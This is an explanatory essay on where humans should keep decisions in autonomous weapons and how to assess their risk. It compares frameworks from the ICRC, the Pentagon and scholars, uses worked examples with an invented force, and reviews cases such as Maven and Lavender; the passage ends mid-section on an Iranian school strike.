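# Where humans should remain in the loop in autonomous military systems, and whether risk should be assessed per system or across interacting systems

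## What it means for a human to be in the loop

Autonomous military systems are weapons, vehicles and software that carry out some part of finding, choosing or attacking targets on their own. Landmines have worked this way for well over a century, and since around 1980 warships have carried guns that can fire on incoming missiles automatically. Armed forces are now adding cameras, machine learning and cheap drones. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, warned in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces are also loosening the limits on where they use such weapons and against what.

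The first question is which decisions in an attack must be left to a person. The second is whether to assess risk for one weapon, for all the systems a force has connected, or for the systems of both sides in the fight. The questions are related because an officer who can comfortably supervise one weapon may be unable to supervise a hundred, and a fault that seems tolerable in one weapon is more serious if all hundred share it.

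### Autonomous weapons, remote drones and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to the ICRC, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon has chosen a profile but does not know which object will match it, or exactly when and where.

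A weapon can meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon without using artificial intelligence. The ICRC includes mines, close-range guns that defend ships, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and then dive on a target. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses almost the same wording but does not apply to mines. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon dropped the word "human" before "operator" when it revised the text, though the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

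States also discuss these weapons in Geneva, by consensus, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The expert group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. Under that wording, one system could consist of a launcher, a separate radar and the software that joins them. Definitions differ enough that Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means.

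Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on how people use it as well as on how it works. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, that an operator has selected. An officer who picks out three tanks at a bridge has selected targets. If the officer instead orders munitions to attack any tank of a particular model within ten kilometres, the weapon that carries out the order is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group. Homing missiles that lock on after launch can count as semi-autonomous only because crews follow tactics meant to keep anything else out of the seeker's view.

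A crew flies a remotely piloted drone, chooses its target and releases its weapon, though from the ground the drone can look like an autonomous one. The technical gap between the two may be small. Britain's Ministry of Defence wrote in a 2011 doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensor data. The British campaign group Article 36 quoted the passage critically in *Killer Robots* (2013).

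A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans to a person but does not itself fire. It falls outside the definition no matter how much it shapes the attack, and the ICRC leaves such tools out of its paper. An analyst who approves a hundred of its proposals in an hour has formally made a hundred decisions, but how much judgment went into them depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

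### The targeting cycle

Every attack, with or without machines, is part of a longer sequence called the targeting cycle. Commanders set objectives, staff find and choose targets, somebody attacks, and somebody assesses the result and feeds it into the next round. Military manuals divide the cycle into steps differently. If a brigade wants to use loitering munitions against rocket launchers that are shelling a town, people can act at six points in the cycle.

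Years before the brigade uses the weapon, engineers choose its sensors and decide which readings will count as a rocket launcher and what the munition does when it loses contact. Under the Pentagon's directive, they also have to build the weapon so that if it cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it breaks off or gets further input from the operator. With machine learning, the software may go on changing after activation, and then the weapon in flight no longer matches the engineers' design. The Geneva draft would have states prevent a weapon from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention.

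The rules of engagement come next. These are orders that define when and against what troops may use force. Here the commander might allow attacks on launchers but forbid any within 500 metres of the town's hospital.

The staff then draw up a target list. An entry for an ordinary weapon identifies a specific object and its location, such as a launcher in a particular orchard, but an entry for an autonomous weapon may give only a type of object and an area, within which the munition uses its sensors to find a specific target.

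Launch is the last point at which a human is certain to make a decision. The officer sets the area, the hours and the number of munitions. The Geneva draft lists much the same variables for states to limit: target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself.

What a person can do after launch depends on the equipment. If the munition sends back a picture and waits for a decision, a person can approve or refuse that strike. An autonomous weapon, by definition, attacks without waiting for approval. Somebody may still be able to abort the attack, but only with a working link, enough time, and some sign that it is going wrong. Under the Geneva draft, states should ensure that they can deactivate a weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it carries a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. A munition that nobody can recall would seem to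 satisfy that wording if it eventually switches itself off.

The earlier a person acts in the sequence, the less they know about the actual strike. The engineer knows about rocket launchers in general, the launching officer knows the valley, and only someone looking at the picture can see that the "launcher" is a crane. A listener therefore learns very little from the bare claim that a weapon has a human in the loop. As Article 36 pointed out, nobody envisages a fully autonomous weapon for which no human sets any parameters. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* contains the firmer position that human input in the earlier phases cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use.

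### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand covers only the end of the cycle, from launch onwards.

A human is in the loop when that person must approve each attack. One example is the Reaper, an armed drone that British forces flew over Afghanistan. The British government told parliament in 2012 that all use of the drone's weapons depended on commands from the flight crew.

A human is on the loop when the weapon can start an attack without approval but a supervisor can watch and stop it. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on warships, can detect, track and fire on an incoming missile in this way. The ICRC notes that guns of this class let the user cancel or suspend an attack, and that a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time. The Pentagon's definition of "operator-supervised" also requires that the operator be able to end the engagement before unacceptable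 levels of damage occur. This is hard because there is little time to intervene. For illustration, if a missile flies at 300 metres a second and the radar detects it three kilometres away, the supervisor has ten seconds to notice, understand and act.

When humans are out of the loop, nobody can do either once the weapon is active. SMArt 155 is an artillery shell that releases submunitions over a target area, where they descend, scan the ground and fire at a vehicle whose signature matches. The crew cannot intervene after firing the gun. Article 36 cited Phalanx and SMArt 155 together as weapons already in service that attack on sensor readings. According to the group, the argument for their lawful use is that the operator understands how the sensor works and controls where it operates, or for how long.

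These labels describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. A system may wait for approval in one mode and not in another, and the Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that *can* select and engage targets alone, whichever mode the crew has chosen.

### What the law asks of the people who attack

Three duties under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, come up constantly in this debate. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, not civilians, civilian property, or people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids attacking a lawful target if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the practical steps attackers must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less destructive weapon when one is enough, and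 calling off an attack if the facts turn out to be different.

None of these duties can be reduced to a measurement. Article 36 observed that no one can explain where the tipping point in proportionality lies, and that finding it takes a moral judgement. The duties also bind people, not equipment, so a commander cannot fulfil them by buying a weapon that someone else has certified.

The duties apply to "attacks", and lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC's view, which it presents as one among several, is that it begins when the weapon is activated. If that is right, the officer has to assess before launch every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, allowing for changes the officer could reasonably foresee. Such changes are more likely with a lorry, which may carry shells at noon and villagers an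 hour later, than with a warship.

### Where the three phrases came from

Three phrases compete to name what people should keep, and they began in different places.

The Pentagon's standard for human involvement is the oldest. The first version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The revised directive, which Paul Scharre analysed in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), keeps that phrase. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original. The phrase sets a standard for design and does not require a human to approve each attack.

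The term "meaningful human control" comes from the group Article 36, which in April 2013 called on the British government to commit to such control "over individual attacks". Ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted to know what that promise meant. It listed some minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why something has been suggested as a target. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for what happens. The group allowed that one attack might include several target objects, but said control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need their own timely consideration.

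UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that people were using the phrase "meaningful human control" without its last three words, "over individual attacks". The shorter phrase left open whether humans should control the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack, so two governments could endorse it and mean quite different things.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". Delegates were still arguing about its meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The December 2025 draft treats such judgement and control as necessary for lawful use, with the required control depending on the weapon and the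 circumstances. The expert group's final report of September 2026 affirms both judgement and control, as Human Rights Watch noted in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

### Risk, and the thing that has it

Risk here means the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a loitering munition has a 1 in 100 chance of striking the wrong vehicle on each flight, and a wrong strike kills two civilians. The risk is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 expected civilian deaths per flight.

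In its directive, the Pentagon asks designers to minimise both parts of risk, "the probability and consequences of failures". It defines failure broadly, to include human error, broken communications, coding mistakes, enemy cyber-attacks, jamming and decoys. The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still completing the mission, not to rule out firing altogether, so someone has to decide what level is acceptable. The ICRC also counts the escalation of a conflict among the dangers, and that is much harder to quantify than deaths.

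The unit of analysis, the thing whose risk is being assessed, may be one weapon, a network of systems or the systems of both sides together, and the choice affects the answer. If the force in the illustration makes a hundred flights, the expected number of deaths is 100 × 0.02 = 2. This average is the same whether the wrong strikes come singly over several months or all in one afternoon. The difference would matter a good deal to a commander, who could not learn from tests of a single munition which pattern to expect.

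The 1 in 100 figure may be wrong outside the test range. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and unforeseen interactions with other weapon systems, including the enemy's, among the dangers that autonomous weapons pose to civilians. Separately built systems interact when their behaviour depends on one another's outputs, and a probability that testers measured on one system alone may not hold once the others are switched on.

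### An invented force

The calculations in later sections all use one imaginary force. It corresponds to no real unit, and every number in it is an illustration.

| Part of the force | Number | What it does | What the supervising officer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition | 100, all identical | Circles over an assigned area and dives on a vehicle that matches its target profile | Set the area, the time and the profile; launch; abort over the data link |
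| Air-defence battery | 1 | Fires on approaching aircraft, missiles and drones | Switch it on; watch; stop it firing |
| Target-nomination tool | 1 | Proposes targets and cannot fire | Accept or reject each proposal |

The same recognition software labels objects in the munitions' camera feeds, the battery's sensor data and the tool's imagery, and one data link carries reports and commands among the three. A real force might well use different software for aircraft and for lorries, but this example uses the same software for both so that the effect of a single fault is easy to follow.

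One officer supervises all 102 systems. The officer is in the loop for the tool's proposals and on the loop for the battery. For the munitions, the officer's role depends on the data link. While the link works, the officer can call off a dive and is on the loop. If it fails, the officer is out of the loop for every munition already in the air, even though nobody has changed a setting.

Assessors need a test range and a supply of munitions to assess one munition. To assess the force, they need to run all 102 systems together, with the link, the shared software and a tired officer. To assess both sides at once, they also need to know how the enemy's systems behave, but they won't have those systems to test.

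## Which decisions should stay with a human

An officer supervising 102 systems cannot make every decision. Somebody has to settle in advance which decisions the officer keeps, which belong to engineers or planners, and which steps software may carry out alone. Campaigners, lawyers, philosophers and soldiers have given at least six answers, which differ most over what should happen after launch and over weapons that target people.

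### A human approves every attack

The simplest rule is that a person must approve each strike before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) names the philosopher Peter Asaro among those who hold that an operator must start each individual attack with a "near-time decision", made shortly before the strike. A narrower rule covers only attacks on people. In a joint appeal quoted in *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross".

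The argument from dignity concerns how a person dies, even when the strike is lawful and accurate. A soldier who walks past an anti-personnel weapon dies because a sensor reading matched a stored profile. Nobody considered that particular soldier and judged the killing justified. The Holy See, among others, regards this as wrong however advanced the machine.

Accountability is a more practical worry. Criminal courts usually convict people only for what they knew, intended and could have prevented. The engineer who designed a munition that attacks an ambulance did not launch it, and the officer who did may have had no reason to expect an ambulance to match the target profile. A person who saw the image and approved the strike could be held responsible. In November 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots listed the erosion of accountability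 among the dangers of these weapons.

Another argument is that legal judgments about a person's status often depend on facts that sensors do not detect. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. A thief who wants them for personal gain remains protected from attack, but one who is taking them to the enemy loses that protection for as long as the theft lasts. A camera would record the same movements in both cases. The ICRC concedes that people find such judgments difficult too.

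An approval can be worthless, though, if the operator is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", an example Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow. In the invented force, suppose that an officer needs two minutes to look at a picture properly, and that all hundred munitions find a vehicle within the same half hour. One officer can decide on 15 of them. Deciding on all hundred would take seven officers, or one officer spending 18 seconds on each picture.

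Supporters of the rule can reply that this is a reason to have more officers or fewer munitions. Finding out how well people check machines under pressure requires experiments. Incoming missiles are a harder problem for the rule, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to fire at them. The narrower version of the rule avoids this problem because concerns about surrender and dignity don't apply to missiles.

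Artillery poses a problem for the dignity argument, because gunners have long killed people they never saw. One answer is that an observer or planner chose the target, but armies also shell woods where they only think there are troops. Anyone who makes the argument must either condemn some of those attacks too or explain why it matters that a human made the guess.

### Two bans and a set of limits

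The ICRC starts from an officer's duty to assess, before launch, every strike an autonomous weapon might make. It does not ask for a person to approve each strike. An officer can make this assessment only if the number of possible outcomes is small, so each ban or limit the ICRC proposes removes outcomes that the officer could not foresee. The ICRC says it aims to prevent the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not to ban them all.

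One ban would cover weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to blind firing. It is concerned about opaque machine learning, especially software that keeps changing during an attack, and about swarms that behave in ways nobody designed into their members. A commander would know only the probabilities of what such a swarm might do, and the ICRC doubts that this is enough to direct an attack. Artillery shells also scatter according to probabilities, but the difference is presumably that gunners have measured that scatter many times, which nobody can do for a swarm meeting an enemy for the first time.

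The other ban would cover weapons that target people. A soldier can change from a lawful target to a protected person within seconds, and the signs vary. Some states take a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look like one about to shoulder it. Swarms of such weapons might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on that basis. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also warns that police might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary, and that criminals or armed groups might get hold of them.

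Landmines are the ICRC's main evidence that limits alone can fail. States restricted them in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, with requirements for fencing, monitoring and a limited working life. A year later most states decided that these limits were not enough for mines set off by a person and banned them, though anti-vehicle mines remained legal. The ICRC's proposed ban uses the language of mine law and would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons".

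Autonomous weapons that neither ban covered could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A hotel becomes a military objective when troops sleep in it and stops being one when they leave, so an officer's classification at launch may not hold for as long as the weapon operates. Objects that are military by nature are also easier to recognise. A weapon that looks for the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, but one that looks for utility trucks used by soldiers may well hit civilians fleeing in a similar truck. The ICRC (2022) gave this rule only as an example of a possible limit. By August 2026 the ICRC was asking for it as a treaty provision, because the latest Geneva draft had left it out.

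Limits on time, area and number of strikes have the same purpose. The longer a munition circles and the wider its area, the more likely something is to change after the officer's assessment. The ICRC would also confine these weapons to places without civilians, which would rule out their use in nearly all urban fighting.

Finally, users must be able to supervise the weapon and stop it in time. A weapon that does not allow this would have to destroy or neutralise itself, and carry a backup that switches it off when it no longer serves its purpose. In the ICRC's view, such a device does not by itself fulfil the user's duty to take precautions. The law may require a commander to use a slower weapon if doing so is feasible and would let a person stop a mistaken strike.

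An army fighting insurgents would object that its enemy has pickup trucks rather than tanks, and sometimes hides rocket launchers in civilian lorries, so the limits would favour whoever disguises their weapons best. The ICRC's scheme still lets a commander attack the pickup with a weapon that a person aims, though that may be slower and may expose the commander's own troops.

The proposed ban does not protect the people inside a tank. Excluding tanks makes sense if the reason for the ban is the risk of mistakes, because the ICRC claims only that this risk is significantly lower with tanks. Its legal paper leaves the ethical arguments aside. The exclusion is harder to justify if the main concern is dignity, since a soldier would lose protection by climbing into a vehicle.

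### Control over the whole targeting cycle

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, thinks the final decision to fire is the wrong place to look for human control. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she complained that nobody knows what "meaningful human control" means in practice, and that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the conditions in which armed forces work. After examining those conditions, she concluded that meaningful human control is "not the only, or the best, approach" to describing what humans should do.

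A pilot may drop a guided bomb through cloud onto coordinates that planners chose the day before. The pilot cannot see the target and knows much less about it than the analysts, lawyers and commander who approved it. Anyone who looked only at the release would find very little control, even though many people had examined the target. In a related case, Just Security's *Defining Meaningful Human Control* treats fighter pilots who fire at an aircraft beyond visual range as having meaningful control, although they rely entirely on sensors.

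On this account, people exercise control at every step of the targeting cycle up to launch. A piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, by someone who co-wrote early papers on meaningful human control, similarly describes human control as the structures people create to manage war, a definition that does not include physical control of the weapon.

The planners in the bombing example studied a particular building, but planners using a loitering munition may have studied only a type of vehicle and a valley, and further planning will not tell them which vehicle will match. The ICRC also holds that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because of the duty to call off an attack if the facts change. If twenty people each make a small part of the decision, each may assume that another checked for the hospital.

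A force can deal with the last problem by naming the person responsible for each check. The other two are more serious. Ekelhof gives good reasons to examine the earlier decisions, particularly when software proposes the targets, but they do not show that an early decision can replace a late one.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven asked what control must involve for someone to be morally responsible for the result. They began with a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia does not meet the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed does not meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the theory to a weapon together with the people and procedures around it, and arrived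 at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.

**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

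Tracking depends on what a system would do if the facts were different, such as whether it would detect children at the target and hold back. A good record is not enough to show this. The paper describes image software that separated wolves from huskies without error, but somebody then noticed that it was using the background to tell them apart. Most of the wolves in the training pictures stood in snow, so the software would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

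The invented force could have the same fault. Suppose engineers trained its recognition software on pictures of rocket launchers, most of them under camouflage netting, and it found every launcher in the trials. A farmer then throws a net over a lorry full of hay, and a munition dives on it. The system fails the tracking condition because it would attack anything of about the right size under a net.

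Whether it meets the tracing condition depends on what people knew. Say the engineers knew about the netting but assumed the officer would keep the munitions away from farms. The officer accepted responsibility for the launch but believed the software recognised launchers. Nobody both knew about the netting and accepted responsibility for the launch, so the tracing condition isn't met either, even though everyone was competent at their own job and meant no harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this kind of gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overrate it.

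If the engineers tell the officer about the netting, one person now satisfies tracing. The officer can then send the munitions only to desert with no farms. That may satisfy tracking too, without any change to the software, because the authors allow designers to change the surroundings instead of the machine. Their civilian example is a separate lane for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists.

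This puts the two authors between Asaro and the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who argued that commanders keep enough control if they properly follow targeting procedures such as NATO's. They agree with Roorda that the person in control can be far from the strike in time and distance, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander can follow every step and still misjudge the weapon. They add that a system that started attacks without supervision on a present-day battlefield where civilians are moving about would not be under meaningful human control.

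A war criminal can pass both tests. A commander who uses a weapon because they know it cannot spare civilians understands the system and gets the result they wanted. The authors accept this objection. They hold that control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable, and that in such a case it is at least clear whom to prosecute.

Vagueness is a bigger problem for an officer who has to decide whether to launch. The conditions do not specify how much responsiveness is enough, or whose reasons count when the engineer, the commander and the legislature disagree. The paper's response is that thresholds must depend on the use. Its account is more useful for finding faults than as a rule of engagement, but it reveals the netting fault, which an officer with 18 seconds per picture could easily miss.

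### Judgment at design and launch

Other writers think that people can exercise enough judgment when they design a weapon and when they launch it. The Pentagon's directive leaves room for this. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, has argued that a weapon is not unlawful merely because no human is in the loop. In his view, its lawfulness depends on whether it can distinguish targets from civilians where the commander uses it. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* also doubts that the phrase adds much to existing law. Commanders already have to gather information about the target, the area and the weapon's effects, and they exercise control when they decide whether to use an autonomous weapon.

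Missile defence is the clearest case against requiring human approval for each shot. The supervisor in the earlier example had ten seconds, and the ship could be lost while waiting for approval. Armed forces also use active protection systems, which shoot down projectiles coming at a vehicle. The ICRC does not propose banning these systems or the guns that defend ships.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not panic or want revenge, and because it has no life to protect, it can hold its fire until the target is more certain. American officials have also argued in Geneva that autonomous functions can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties.

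Neither argument applies easily to a munition that searches for vehicles in a farming valley. An object flying at a warship at 300 metres a second is probably a threat, but many harmless vehicles look like military lorries. Arkin's claim is also about machines that do not yet exist. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the critics that current robots cannot reason about proportionality or tell an ordinary civilian from one who has joined the fighting.

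Defenders can answer that trials could show this. A force could allow autonomous attacks only in settings where the weapon had made fewer mistakes than people. They can also point out that refusing a more accurate weapon means more civilians die. The duty to take precautions seems to support them. If it can require a commander to choose a slower weapon because it spares civilians, it should also favour an autonomous one that spares more.

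A human decision at launch may not satisfy the legal duty to verify targets. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) examines what that duty requires when the weapon selects the target.

### Meaningful human command

The newest proposal, *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), drops the word "control" and starts from mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of the mission, the result to achieve and the limits, and subordinates choose how to carry it out. Meaningful human command extends this practice to machines, which operate autonomously within the bounds of the human commander's intent. Devitt had used the phrase in 2023 for directives that commanders would write in advance, much as patients do for their medical care.

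Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system with the ability to intervene. They think combat makes this impractical, because the enemy can jam a permanent data link and waiting for a person gives up the speed that made the system worth buying. They also deny that autonomy creates an accountability gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads up to deployment.

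Their worked example is a fictional casualty evacuation. A commander puts an unconscious soldier aboard an uncrewed vehicle and orders it to favour concealment over speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message to the commander fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour after learning of it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

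For an ambulance, this was probably the right outcome. If the vehicle had been a loitering munition and the limit had been the 500 metres around the town's hospital, approval afterwards would have come too late to protect anyone inside. The example doesn't involve an attack, so it does not show that the model works for the decisions people argue about most.

The comparison with subordinates also has weak points. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a principle of mission command in most of the armies they compare, does not apply to machines, and they replace it with the commander's confidence in the machine. They aim to shape the machine's choices with constraints and preferences rather than predict what it will do, which they say may be impossible in some circumstances. The ICRC, however, would ban a weapon whose effects the user cannot predict. Hepworth and colleagues also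 place accountability at the level of the military unit, while the tracing condition requires at least one identifiable person.

Supporters of the proposal could answer that the machine must stay within behaviour the force has certified, and that nobody can fully predict a human lieutenant either. A commander could also order munitions to break off whenever the link fails. But this would restore much of the control the proposal was meant to replace, and the munitions would again depend on a link the enemy can jam.

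### Agreement, and the choices that depend on values

None of these authors proposes a weapon that launches itself. They all expect people to remain answerable for attacks, and none would be satisfied with approval from someone who does not understand what they are approving. Only the strictest approval rule would stop a supervised gun from firing at a missile. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observed that the call to keep all weapons under human control has gained support across the spectrum of opinion. In the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons* (2018), Ekelhof compared the rival phrases and judged that most disputes were at the margins. Human Rights Watch told the Geneva talks that the exact term matters less than what it describes.

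Ekelhof's judgment now looks optimistic. Whether to allow weapons that target people and whether an attack may continue after the communications link fails are large questions, but tests can help with parts of them. Trials can measure how often a munition picks the wrong vehicle, and an examiner can check whether an officer knows what the software mistakes for a launcher.

Other parts will remain however good the tests are. The munition from the first section has two expected civilian deaths per hundred flights. Suppose that when a tired officer approves each dive, wrong strikes become twice as common, at 1 flight in 50. At two deaths per wrong strike, the approved version kills 100 × 0.02 × 2 = 4 civilians per hundred flights. Someone who wants the fewest deaths will choose the autonomous version, while someone who believes that no machine should kill without a human judgment may accept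 the two extra deaths. Another trial would not resolve their disagreement, because they can agree on every number and still choose differently.

A human should also decide how to divide risk between civilians and soldiers. A slower weapon that gives an officer time to check the target again may protect civilians but expose the officer's own soldiers for longer. Tests can estimate both risks, but they cannot determine how many people in one group a commander should endanger to protect the other.

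The table applies each answer to the invented force, assuming the munitions are searching for rocket launchers. Each cell lists the decisions that stay with a human.

| Answer | Loitering munitions | Air-defence battery | Target-nomination tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human approves every attack | Every dive, from a live picture. Under the narrower rule, only if the launcher's crew count as the target | Every shot. Under the narrower rule, at most shots at aircraft with people aboard | Every proposal, with enough time to check it |
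| Two bans and a set of limits | Target type, area, time, number of strikes and launch, then whether to call off a dive | When to switch it on, and when to stop it | The proposed limits do not cover the tool, but a person must still judge whether each attack is lawful |
| Control over the whole targeting cycle | Objectives, rules of engagement, target list and launch | Rules on what it may fire at, and when to switch it on | What the tool searches for, and which proposals join the target list |
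| Tracking and tracing | Launch, by somebody who knows what the software mistakes for a launcher and accepts responsibility | Switching on, by somebody with the same knowledge of its errors | Acceptance, by somebody who knows what the tool tends to get wrong |
| Judgment at design and launch | Target profile, area, time and launch, but not each dive | Settings and switching on, with an override if there is time | Whether to act on a proposal |
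| Meaningful human command | Purpose, limits, and what the munition does if the link fails | Purpose, limits, and when it must report back | Priorities, and the choice among the options it offers |

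## Checking that the human can exercise control

Every answer in the last table leaves some decisions to a person, so an assessor has to find out whether that person could really have decided differently. Five checks are usually enough to establish this. The assessor does them in order because failing an early one makes the later ones almost irrelevant. For example, a second source of information doesn't help an officer who has no time to look at it.

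| Check | What the assessor does | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Times a proper check in a trial, then compares it with the time each decision gets in use | Hard cases take the same few seconds as easy ones |
| Independent information | Lists what the reviewer can see that the tool did not use | All the reviewers cite the same record or picture |
| Understanding of the system | Shows the reviewer sample cases and asks which ones the tool will get wrong | The reviewer cannot predict the errors, or expects the tool to catch things it does not look for |
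| Authority to refuse | Plants false proposals and follows what happens to the rejections | Rejecting needs a written explanation and accepting needs one click, or superiors overrule most rejections |
| Working means to stop an attack | Orders an abort in a realistic trial and times it | The command arrives after impact, or nobody knows who may send it |

### How many proposals are wrong

Weak review does little harm if the tool is nearly always right, but a tool that sounds accurate can be wrong most of the time.

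Suppose the invented force's target-nomination tool scans 10,000 objects, of which 200 (2 per cent) are lawful targets. The tool has 95 per cent sensitivity, so it flags 95 per cent of the lawful targets, and 95 per cent specificity, so it correctly ignores 95 per cent of the other objects. It therefore flags 200 × 0.95 = 190 lawful targets and 9,800 × 0.05 = 490 other objects. Only 190 of its 680 flags, about 28 per cent, are correct, because other objects greatly outnumber lawful targets.

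A reviewer who removes 80 per cent of the false flags and none of the correct ones leaves 98 false flags and 190 correct ones. About 66 per cent of the list is then correct, a big improvement that engineers could match only by raising the tool's specificity to 99 per cent. But a third of the approved list is still wrong, and real reviewers also reject correct flags. If this reviewer rejected half of them, 95 correct flags would remain alongside the 98 false ones.

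Real figures are hard to find. The American military's main tool of this kind is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 per cent. The current version may do much better. A commander also cannot work out from a single accuracy rate how many flags will be false, because that depends on how rare the targets are.

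### Time

If the tool makes 100 nominations an hour, one reviewer has 3,600 ÷ 100 = 36 seconds for each. In the earlier example, looking at a picture properly took two minutes. Suppose a full check, which also compares the location with a recent map and a second source, takes five minutes. Checking 100 nominations would then take 500 minutes of work every hour, or 8.3 people's time, so the force needs nine reviewers, but it has one officer, who is also supervising a hundred munitions and an air-defence battery.

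Armed forces want these tools partly because the tools reduce the number of staff needed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an American corps that used Maven with only twenty people and performed comparably to a targeting cell in the Iraq war that needed more than two thousand support staff. Before treating this reduction as a benefit, an assessor would want to know how many of those support staff had been checking targets.

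The best-known dispute about review time concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that they often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. He wrote that they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

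The Israeli military denied this, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the report of decisions made within seconds was "likely incorrect". Relying on a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

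The public evidence does not show which account is right, but each would call for a different remedy. If officers had only 20 seconds per name, the force needed more officers or fewer names. More time per name would have changed little if commanders had chosen to accept doubtful identifications.

### Independent information

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Other reports put the dead at 175 or more. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not released a report by mid-October. An official said the investigation was ongoing, though others said it had been nearly complete for months.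 Most of what is known about the findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

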